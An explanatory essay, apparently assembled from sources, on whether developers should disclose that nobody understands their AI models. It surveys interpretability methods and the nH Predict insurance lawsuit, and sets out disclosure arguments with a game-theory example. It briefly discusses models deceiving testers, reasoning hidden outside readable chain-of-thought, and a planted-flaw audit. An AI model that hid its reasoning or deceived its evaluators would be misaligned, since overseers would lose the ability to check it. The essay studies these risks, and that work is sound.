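# Should the public be told when an AI system is released whose internal logic no human understands?

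## What does it mean to say that no human understands an AI system?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Their developers, the companies that train and release them, can describe in detail how they built these systems but cannot fully explain how a finished system arrives at its answers. One view is that the public should be told this plainly whenever such a system is released. Another is that people can rely on a well-tested system without understanding it, as they do with other things they can't explain. Both views depend on what "understand" means, and the word covers several different things.

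### How training produces a method that nobody wrote

A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing every negative total with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A large model has many billions of weights. They stay the same from one question to the next, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Weights and activations together make up a model's internals.

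At the start of training the weights are random, and the output is nonsense. For a language model, the developer's software takes a passage of text, hides the next word and has the network assign a probability to every word that could follow. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 2 per cent. The software turns this into an error score, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, so L = −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. (A probability of 50 per cent would score about 0.7.) It then works out, for every weight w, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

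new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, which the developer chooses. The software then repeats the procedure on other passages an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in the same way towards a different target, such as answers that human raters prefer.

Nobody in this process writes down a fact about France or a way to look it up. If the finished model answers correctly, some arrangement of weights makes it do so, and the developer knows this only because the answer is right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

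Whoever holds an AI model can read the numbers inside it. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers can observe and alter a network's internal states directly, which nobody can do as readily with a brain. Making sense of those states is harder. In the easy case, a single unit of the network (a neuron) activates strongly at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. But many neurons respond to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, and a network may also use concepts that people have no word for.

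### Four things a person might understand

*Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, a Scientific American explainer for general readers, uses the example of a model that marks where a dog appears in a new picture. A learning algorithm produces the model from a large set of dog photographs. A person could understand such a model at four levels.

The first is the training process, meaning which photographs the developer used, who labelled them, and how and for how long the software adjusted the weights. The developer made these choices and can write them down, although nobody has read more than a small fraction of a language model's training text.

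The second is the architecture, the fixed plan of the network, which specifies how many layers there are, how they connect and what arithmetic each performs. Engineers designed this too, and they can usually describe it in a few pages.

The third is the general algorithm that the model has learned. The dog spotter might respond to the shape of the muzzle and ears, or it might have learned that photographs of dogs tend to contain lawns. The training process and the architecture are compatible with either, and the test score may be too. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may work very differently, one using features that remain reliable in new settings and the other using a shortcut that fails there.

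The fourth is the reason for one particular output, such as why the model labeled a wolf in a photograph as a dog. Someone who knew the whole general algorithm could work that out, but knowing the reason for one output does not reveal the whole algorithm. An investigator might find that hiding the grass in that photograph removes the "dog" label, and still not know what the model does with photographs taken indoors.

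In a sense, every output of an AI system can already be explained, because a computer can give a complete and correct list of the multiplications and additions that produced it. But that list would run to billions of lines, and reading it would not help a person understand why the system gave that answer. People want a shorter explanation that they can follow and that still holds when conditions change. A useful standard is mechanistic understanding, which means having an explanation of the system's behaviour in terms of its internals that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them.

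Saying that no human understands a model mostly means that no one knows its general algorithm or the reasons for its individual outputs. This lack of understanding is a matter of degree, since researchers have worked out how some small networks and fragments of large ones work. A developer who says "we know exactly how our model works" and a critic who replies "nobody knows how it works" may both be right, if the developer means the training process and architecture and the critic means the algorithm and the reasons for outputs.

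### Secret systems and inscrutable ones

People also call a system a "black box" when its owner could explain it but has chosen not to. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone distinguishes this deliberate secrecy from technical complexity, where even the engineers often cannot say why an input produced an output. He also describes a literacy gap, where experts could understand the system but the people it affects and their lawyers lack the training. Of these three, only technical complexity means that no human understands the system.

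His example of secrecy is nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth uses in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth is the deployer here, meaning the organisation that uses a model on other people, and its subsidiary naviHealth built the tool. When a patient leaves hospital for a skilled nursing facility, nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. It compares the patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

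The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the tool decide claims that its insurance documents reserved for clinical staff and physicians. UnitedHealth Group denies this. It told the court in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the tool helps staff plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews, and that only physicians refuse coverage and do so without relying on the tool.

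On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its makers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company also had to name the people who built it and disclose the records and membership of its internal AI Review Board. The judge refused the plaintiffs the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool because she was not persuaded that these were relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. The order requires disclosure to the plaintiffs only and gives the public no direct access.

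The company's objections make this a case about secrecy. When asked for documents on the tool's design, UnitedHealth Group argued that they were irrelevant and burdensome to produce. It did not claim that nobody could explain the tool, and said that papers it had already produced explained what nH Predict was, what went into it and how staff used it. Cofone goes further and interprets the company's resistance as an attempt to avoid revealing what the system was doing. The record shows a dispute over the scope of evidence. The judge agreed with each side on some points and did not rule on whether the tool decided claims. Under the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the plaintiffs' expert disclosures were due in mid-October.

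Cofone argues more convincingly that the most telling facts about nH Predict could be found without understanding how it works. In her order, the judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The plaintiffs allege that about nine in ten refusals were reversed on appeal, while only about one patient in 500 appealed. Neither figure measures the tool by itself. naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when the tool was introduced, and the few patients who appeal may well be those with the strongest cases. The "90 per cent error rate" quoted online is therefore the alleged reversal rate among appealed refusals. Still, anyone with the company's records could have counted the refusals, appeals and reversals years earlier and asked for an explanation.

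A system can be secret, inscrutable, both or neither. An insurer could keep a one-line formula secret even though anyone could understand it. A developer can publish a model's weights, code and training data, but researchers still describe parts of such open systems as black boxes, according to Scientific American. The best-known commercial models are both secret and inscrutable, because their developers withhold the weights and could not fully explain them.

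The two conditions call for different remedies. A judge can order a company to hand over an existing document, but not an explanation that nobody has. In that case the company can disclose only that the explanation is missing and what it does know, such as the training data, the test results and the error rates. As Cofone puts it, a system may be hard to explain fully but still possible to scrutinise.

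### Ways of examining a model

Most of what developers know about a finished model comes from behavioural testing, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs without examining its internals. Testers might show the dog spotter 10,000 new photographs and count the mistakes. This is comparatively fast and cheap, and it gives an error rate for photographs like those in the test, but it does not show which method the model used.

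Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with a network's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them, since correlation is not enough. If a researcher claims that the dog spotter relies on a group of activations that stand for grass, then suppressing those activations should make it miss dogs on lawns. If it finds them as well as before, the claim is wrong or at least incomplete.

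The chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers, can appear to offer an easier way to understand the system. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a network can compute only so much in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step, as a person might write down the working of a hard sum. Developers can read this text and have caught misbehaviour that way.

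But a chain of thought is output that the network generates word by word, with the same arithmetic it uses to generate the answer. A reader sees the words but not the activations that led to them. Nothing guarantees that the written steps are the ones that determined the answer, and some reasoning may take place in the activations without being written down (latent reasoning). Hashim therefore describes the notes as a useful window and an incomplete record. Reading them provides evidence of uncertain quality about the reason for one output, but does not reveal the general algorithm.

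Most of what outsiders learn about this comes from the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer writes and publishes with the model. A system card may describe behavioural tests at length and still leave readers unsure whether anyone can explain the behaviour the tests recorded.

In the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs waited more than two years for a court order settling which documents the company owed them. A duty to disclose that a model is not understood would have to specify in advance who must disclose what, to whom and when. The duty could fall on the developer or the deployer, and the information could go to the public, a regulator or the patient whose claim is at stake. The disclosure could cover the general algorithm or the reasons for individual decisions, and it could be required on the day of release or only once the model begins making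 decisions about people.

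## How much of a current model can researchers explain?

Researchers can now say what many parts of a language model respond to, and they can trace how a model reached some short answers. Nobody can yet explain a whole commercial model well enough to predict what it will do. Researchers have had more success with very small networks. The history of the field by Barez and colleagues includes work showing how toy networks do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Most of the difficulties began when researchers applied methods that worked on such networks to large ones.

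### More concepts than neurons

Some neurons in a network seem to respond to several unrelated things, which hindered early attempts to interpret networks by labeling each neuron with whatever makes it respond. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 guide for lay readers, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, gives the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

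The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with two neurons and five concepts. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and each concept has its own direction, spaced 72 degrees from the next. The network checks for a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 (cos 72°), and the other two are negative. Ignoring readings below 0.5 leaves only "dog", which is correct.

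The scheme can fail when two concepts are active at once. Suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart" on the circle. When "dog" and "heart" are both active, their patterns add up to one that points toward "apple", so "apple" reads 0.62 while "dog" and "heart" read 0.19 each. The network would register an apple that is not there. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in a large body of text. It also works far better with more neurons, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another and so barely interfere.

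If networks do work this way, a list of what each neuron responds to is of little use. Researchers would have to recover the directions first.

### Sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's change of course

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find those directions. It takes the activations h from one layer of the model, converts them into a much longer list f of "features", and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

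f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b values to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ as small as possible. The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations ĥ are from the real ones, h. The second grows with the number and strength of the features in use, so keeping it small holds most features at zero most of the time. The researcher balances the two terms by choosing λ. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

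In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used this method to split 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and no feature accounts for the difference. How much this matters varies with the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder, so no single percentage describes what the method leaves out. Even when the match is good, the features can be flawed. Barez and colleagues note that some never activate, some duplicate each other, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A later guide, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic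 Interpretability Techniques*, describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that could also activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Experiments on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, showed that commonly used scores often cannot establish whether a feature reflects something the model learned.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team put the method to a practical test in 2025. The team wanted to spot harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. A much simpler tool, the linear probe, did this better than sparse autoencoder features did, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It then turned to what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a safety task with a measurable result and using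 whatever works. (They contrast this with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.)

The result is evidence against the usefulness of these features for detection, but it does not prove that they are meaningless. DeepMind also kept working on ways to look inside models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in December the company released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, which it describes as "a microscope". Still, one of the best-resourced teams in the field had decided that it could do useful safety work without first explaining the model.

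### Probes and patches

A linear probe tests for one concept, chosen in advance by the researcher. Astral Codex Ten explains it using a model with three neurons. The researcher gives the model many texts about cats, records the activations and averages them to get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. These numbers define a direction. To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number and adds up the products. Activations of [0.7, 0.2, 0.4] score 0.70, so the text probably involves cats, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. In practice, researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples, some with the concept and some without.

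Probes are cheap enough to run on commercial models while people use them. Anthropic already uses them as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, as Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports. (How well probes detect deception is a separate question, for a later section.)

But a probe covers only the concepts someone thought to look for, and it cannot show that the model uses them, so a probe alone doesn't explain how a model computes its answer. Suppose a probe finds an applicant's sex in the activations of a bank's lending model. The model may have picked that up from the application form and then ignored it. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but they warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

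Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Take two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the first and saves its activations. Then the researcher runs the second but overwrites the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carried information about the landmark. Let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The size of the effect is then

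(D after patching − D for the Colosseum) / (D for the Eiffel Tower − D for the Colosseum)

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it transferred the whole answer. Repeating the measurement for every layer and every word maps where the information travels.

Activation patching provides evidence of cause and effect, which mechanistic understanding requires, and it works on any model whose activations the researcher can edit. But the resulting map holds for one contrast between two prompts, and it shows where the relevant information is, not what the network calculates with it. A single patch can also miss a good deal, because models often store the same fact in several places. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons in language models and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model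 got a fact wrong.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the calculation a model performs on a particular prompt. In Anthropic's version, they replace the model's neurons with learned features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the word the model outputs. They then discard the weak links and group related features, which leaves a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. Finally, they suppress some of the features in the original model to see whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts. Whatever the learned features fail to reproduce appears in the diagram as an unexplained error term.

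Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that a language model often determines words further ahead and then chooses the next word to fit them. The method has corrected some common beliefs about these models, including the belief that because they produce text one word at a time, they compute nothing about later words in advance.

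Tracing a model's circuits is slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and that some of what the researchers saw might be a product of their tools. Current models write thousands of words of reasoning on a hard problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly on the neurons. This removes the error that comes from substituting those features for the neurons, but a person still has to interpret the circuits.

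Other researchers have tried to describe activations in ordinary language. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (May 2026), one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A close match suggests that the text kept most of the information. But some statements in the text could still be false, because the rebuilding may depend on only a few phrases. Even a correct description of one activation would not show what the later layers do with it.

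Gurnee and colleagues' "global workspace" result, from July 2026, is relevant to that last point. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which a small part of the brain's processing becomes available to all its specialised systems at once, while the rest stays within individual systems. A comparable workspace in a language model would be a good place for researchers to look, because whatever entered it could affect many later computations. However, a researcher who read only the workspace would miss any processing outside it.

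### Cammarata's challenge to superposition

Sparse autoencoders are worth the effort mainly if individual neurons are unreadable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

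Cammarata's main example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Looking at the old images again, he noticed that a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle share a V shape. The same neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. (He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.) He proposes that most neurons that appear polysemantic result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

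The two theories differ on why things share a neuron. Under superposition, they share it because they rarely occur together, so a researcher learns nothing from the grouping. On Cammarata's theory, they share it because the network has detected a similarity between them, and a researcher who identifies that similarity learns how the network categorises things. He also reports that the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model that contains the cat-and-car neuron, originally had almost no readable neurons. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons easy to interpret.

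Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. From audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The estimate counts poles, though people often repeat it as 90 per cent of neurons. A neuron that does one job when positive and a different one when negative would still count as two poles with one main job each.

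The percentage also depends on the auditor's judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. An auditor could count that as one function or several. He says that the threshold for counting weak activations changes the percentage, and he treats the figure as a broad indication.

News reports compare the 90 per cent with Cammarata's result from 2023, when a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*) points out that this is not a like-for-like comparison. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's new result for the same model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may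 not be so opaque after all*. That is a large change, although the two studies used different tools and may have used different standards for success.

Other researchers have since supported parts of the case. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the same company's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activity is predictable. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Linsefors (2026) takes an intermediate position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads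 from and adds to, but not in the neurons. She reasons that compression everywhere would create too much interference and that the stream needs it more. If she is right, researchers can read the neurons fairly directly but still have to untangle the stream.

The critics mostly accept that neurons are more readable than people had thought, but they dispute how much this implies. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball was more hopeful about the idea but described the field as "very far from being solved".

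### Whether larger models are easier to explain

Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI systems is falling behind their capability. Barez and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and expect that it may widen as models grow. Cammarata expects growth to help, because larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and each neuron that a researcher explains limits what its neighbours could be doing, as a solved clue does in a crossword.

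*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open models published on the forum LessWrong without peer review, provides some evidence on this question. It builds on a test by Tigges and colleagues, who kept only the most active neurons at each token (a word or part of a word), set the rest to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In one model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts that the test covered raised the prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. The new study measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise within 2.9 per cent.

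In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for a single token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of this type, with increases ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to roughly sixfold in Qwen3.

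Cammarata's 90 per cent concerns the meaning of neurons, not how many are active, and inneratom-ai had yet to test that figure, so these results do not refute it. In a larger model, each neuron may well become easier to name while each answer takes more neurons to explain.

### Why a label for every neuron would not explain a decision

Even if Cammarata's programme succeeded and every neuron in a large model had an accurate label, a list of the neurons behind a ten-token answer would have almost three million entries, at the rate found for the largest Gemma 3 model. A person could not read that list, and a summary would have to omit nearly all of it, with no guarantee that the omitted entries were unimportant.

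The labels would also describe neurons one at a time, while the model uses them together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would reveal the plan. The example is deliberately absurd, but the same problem arises in ordinary behaviour, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

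Moreover, most labels describe what activates a neuron but not what it does next. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One neuron pushes the output towards the name "John" in questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John", so someone who had only that description would not know the neuron's effect on the answer.

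Neurons are also only part of a language model. Attention layers, which sit between the layers of neurons, move information from one word to another. In "The bank refused Maria's loan because she had missed two payments", attention can carry information about Maria to the position of "she". Labelling the neurons does not show which words the model connected in this way.

Labels do have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Such a monitor needs only a few reliable signals, whereas explaining a decision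 requires showing which of the many active neurons caused it.

If neurons labelled "missed payment", "postcode" and "formal letter" were all active when the lending model refused an applicant, any of them, or none, might have caused the refusal. A complete set of labels would help the bank's engineers decide where to start, but to find the cause they would have to change the activity of each neuron, alone and in combination, and see whether the refusal became an approval. They would then have to check whether the pattern held for other applicants.

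## Why tell the public that a model is not understood?

A bank whose engineers cannot find out why its lending model refused an applicant could at least tell the applicant so. The developer that trained the model could go further and tell everyone, on the day of release, that nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its answers. The argument that it should do so has four premises:

1. People bear a risk from the model that they did not choose.
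2. The lack of understanding bears on the size of that risk.
3. The developer knows more about that lack than they do.
4. Saying so costs little.

The case for telling the public also relies on a moral rule that few people would dispute. Someone who exposes others to a risk should tell them what they would want to know about it, if telling them is easy. A landlord who knows that nobody has inspected the wiring in a flat ought to tell the tenant, even if the wiring turns out to be sound.

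### How well the premises hold

Not everyone exposed to the risk chose it. *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for Mozilla (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), distinguishes the people who use an AI system from the people its decisions affect, such as a delivery driver whose pay an algorithm sets or a patient whose doctor uses AI for a diagnosis. Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to use it, perhaps without knowing much about it, but the driver and the patient may never have had a choice. The people with the best claim to a warning are therefore often the least able to act on it. A chatbot user can stop using the product, but a notice would help the patient mainly through other people, such as a hospital manager who reads it and buys a different system.

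The second premise needs rewording, because something can be fully understood and still dangerous, as a chainsaw is. It should say that a lack of understanding limits how sure anyone can be about the size of a risk. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives three reasons why this matters for AI. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour that they did not intend, so they struggle to rule it out. Testing is an especially poor way to detect deceit, and Amodei compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Developers also cannot list all the tricks that would get round a model's safeguards, because they can only discover them one by one. And they cannot set firm limits on a model's errors, which keeps AI out of some uses where a few mistakes would do great harm. Someone who thinks that enough testing can settle these doubts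 will reject even the reworded premise.

The third premise can hold even though the developer doesn't understand the model either, because the developer knows which checks it ran on the model's internals, what they found and which behaviour it could not account for. Outsiders who lack the weights cannot repeat those checks. If the developer admitted only that the model is not fully understood, the public would learn almost none of these details.

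A sentence saying that nobody understands the model would cost nothing to print, but it might drive away the developer's customers. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cite other researchers' view that most citizens would not trust a system if they heard only "We can't explain how it works, but it's really safe". They give no measurement of this. If that view is correct and the system is safe, some people would reject something that would have helped them. Charlotte Tschider argues in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), a Denver Law Review article, that the benefits of an algorithm nobody can explain may outweigh the need to explain it, and mentions an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. Such patients could still decide to use the device after hearing that its makers cannot fully explain it.

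Requiring every developer to disclose that a model is not understood would at least protect candid developers from losing business to those who kept quiet. Without such a requirement, few companies may volunteer the information. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and work on making them transparent. Their companies' leaders rarely made transparency a priority, partly because no law required them to. The sample was small, and only 19 people completed the whole questionnaire. Everyone in it already worked on transparency, so companies without such staff may well do less.

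### What Amodei admitted and what he asked for

Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to make the disclosure, writes in his essay that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the features covered roughly 3 per cent of them at best. Researchers had also traced a few circuits by hand, but he expected there to be millions.

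In his essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's prediction was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. On these dates, the powerful systems could arrive several years before the scan.

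His evidence for optimism included an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew the model had a flaw, while someone examining a new commercial model would not know whether it had one.

Amodei asked governments to make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want the law to require the tests themselves, because the methods were too immature for anyone to know what such a law should require. He also did not propose that each release carry a statement that the model is not understood, although a company that reported honestly on its interpretability tests would come close to making one.

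He has a commercial interest in the proposal. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries where customers need reasons for decisions, and if every company had to describe its interpretability work, customers would see any lead Anthropic had. The proposal may still be good, but other developers could reasonably ask why it singles out this kind of safety work.

### Rivals who cannot see each other's designs

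Amodei expects disclosure to affect the companies as well as the public. They could learn from one another, and everyone could see which companies behaved more responsibly, encouraging a "race to the top". A related argument is that disclosure could help developers avoid designs that make models harder to understand. Suppose two developers could each build a faster model by moving its reasoning out of readable text and into its activations, but both would prefer that neither did so. They might agree to hold back, but if neither can see what the other has built, each has reason to fear that the other is cheating.

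Some invented numbers show how much visibility matters. Say that each release earns a developer 3 if both hold back, 4 if it alone uses the opaque design, 0 if only its rival does, and 1 if both do. When a developer discovers that its rival has switched, it switches too, and both earn 1 from then on. Let δ be the value a developer places on the next release relative to the current one, and let k be the number of releases for which a secret switch earns 4 before the rival finds out. Holding back pays if

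3/(1 − δ) ≥ [4(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With δ = 0.8, the agreement holds if discovery takes four releases (0.8⁴ = 0.41) but fails if it takes five (0.8⁵ = 0.328). A truthful disclosure with every release would shorten discovery to one release (k = 1).

For this purpose, the disclosure would have to describe the design, because a statement that nobody fully understands the model would be the same before and after the switch. The developers would also need some reason to believe each other's disclosures. They might also use those disclosures to copy an opaque design that worked.

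Visibility does not make companies want to hold back, either. Amodei doubted that companies could slow down together even within democratic countries, given how much money AI could earn. He thought compelling evidence of danger might make a joint slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. He expected rivalry between the United States and China to make any slowdown essentially impossible if both reached powerful AI at the same time. A disclosure law in one country would not show its developers what the other was building.

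### Whether anyone would take notice

A detailed account of what a developer checked in a model, and what it failed to explain, would inform even people who have heard that AI is a black box. The common objection that everybody already knows is therefore weak against such an account, though it is a good objection to a general statement that the model is not understood. Even the general fact may be new to some people. Amodei reported in 2025 that people outside the field are "often surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand their own systems, but this is one man's impression, and more people may know it now.

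Another objection is that people ignore warnings. Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, blame disclosure's failure on the politics that produces disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, above all, people's inability to use the information they receive. They add that such laws often harm the people they are meant to help. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the two law professors' later book, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One of his examples is the long online terms that people click past. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, responds that the book overreaches and ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

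For years the best-known of those situations was restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles. In December 1997, a month after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county ordered restaurants to display their inspection grades in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection results and restaurant revenue from 1996 to 1998 with records of hospital admissions. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

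Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurants there could choose whether to show their grade cards, and their hygiene improved almost as much as where the rule applied. This may be because customers would have suspected a restaurant that hid its grade or, as Jin and Leslie caution, because the owners expected the rule to reach them soon.

The hospital finding has not held up well. Jin and Leslie's method was based on comparing the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California:

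effect = (LA after − LA before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

This comparison works only if illness would have followed the same path in both places without the grades. For *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected hospital data back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, and that illness was already falling by then.

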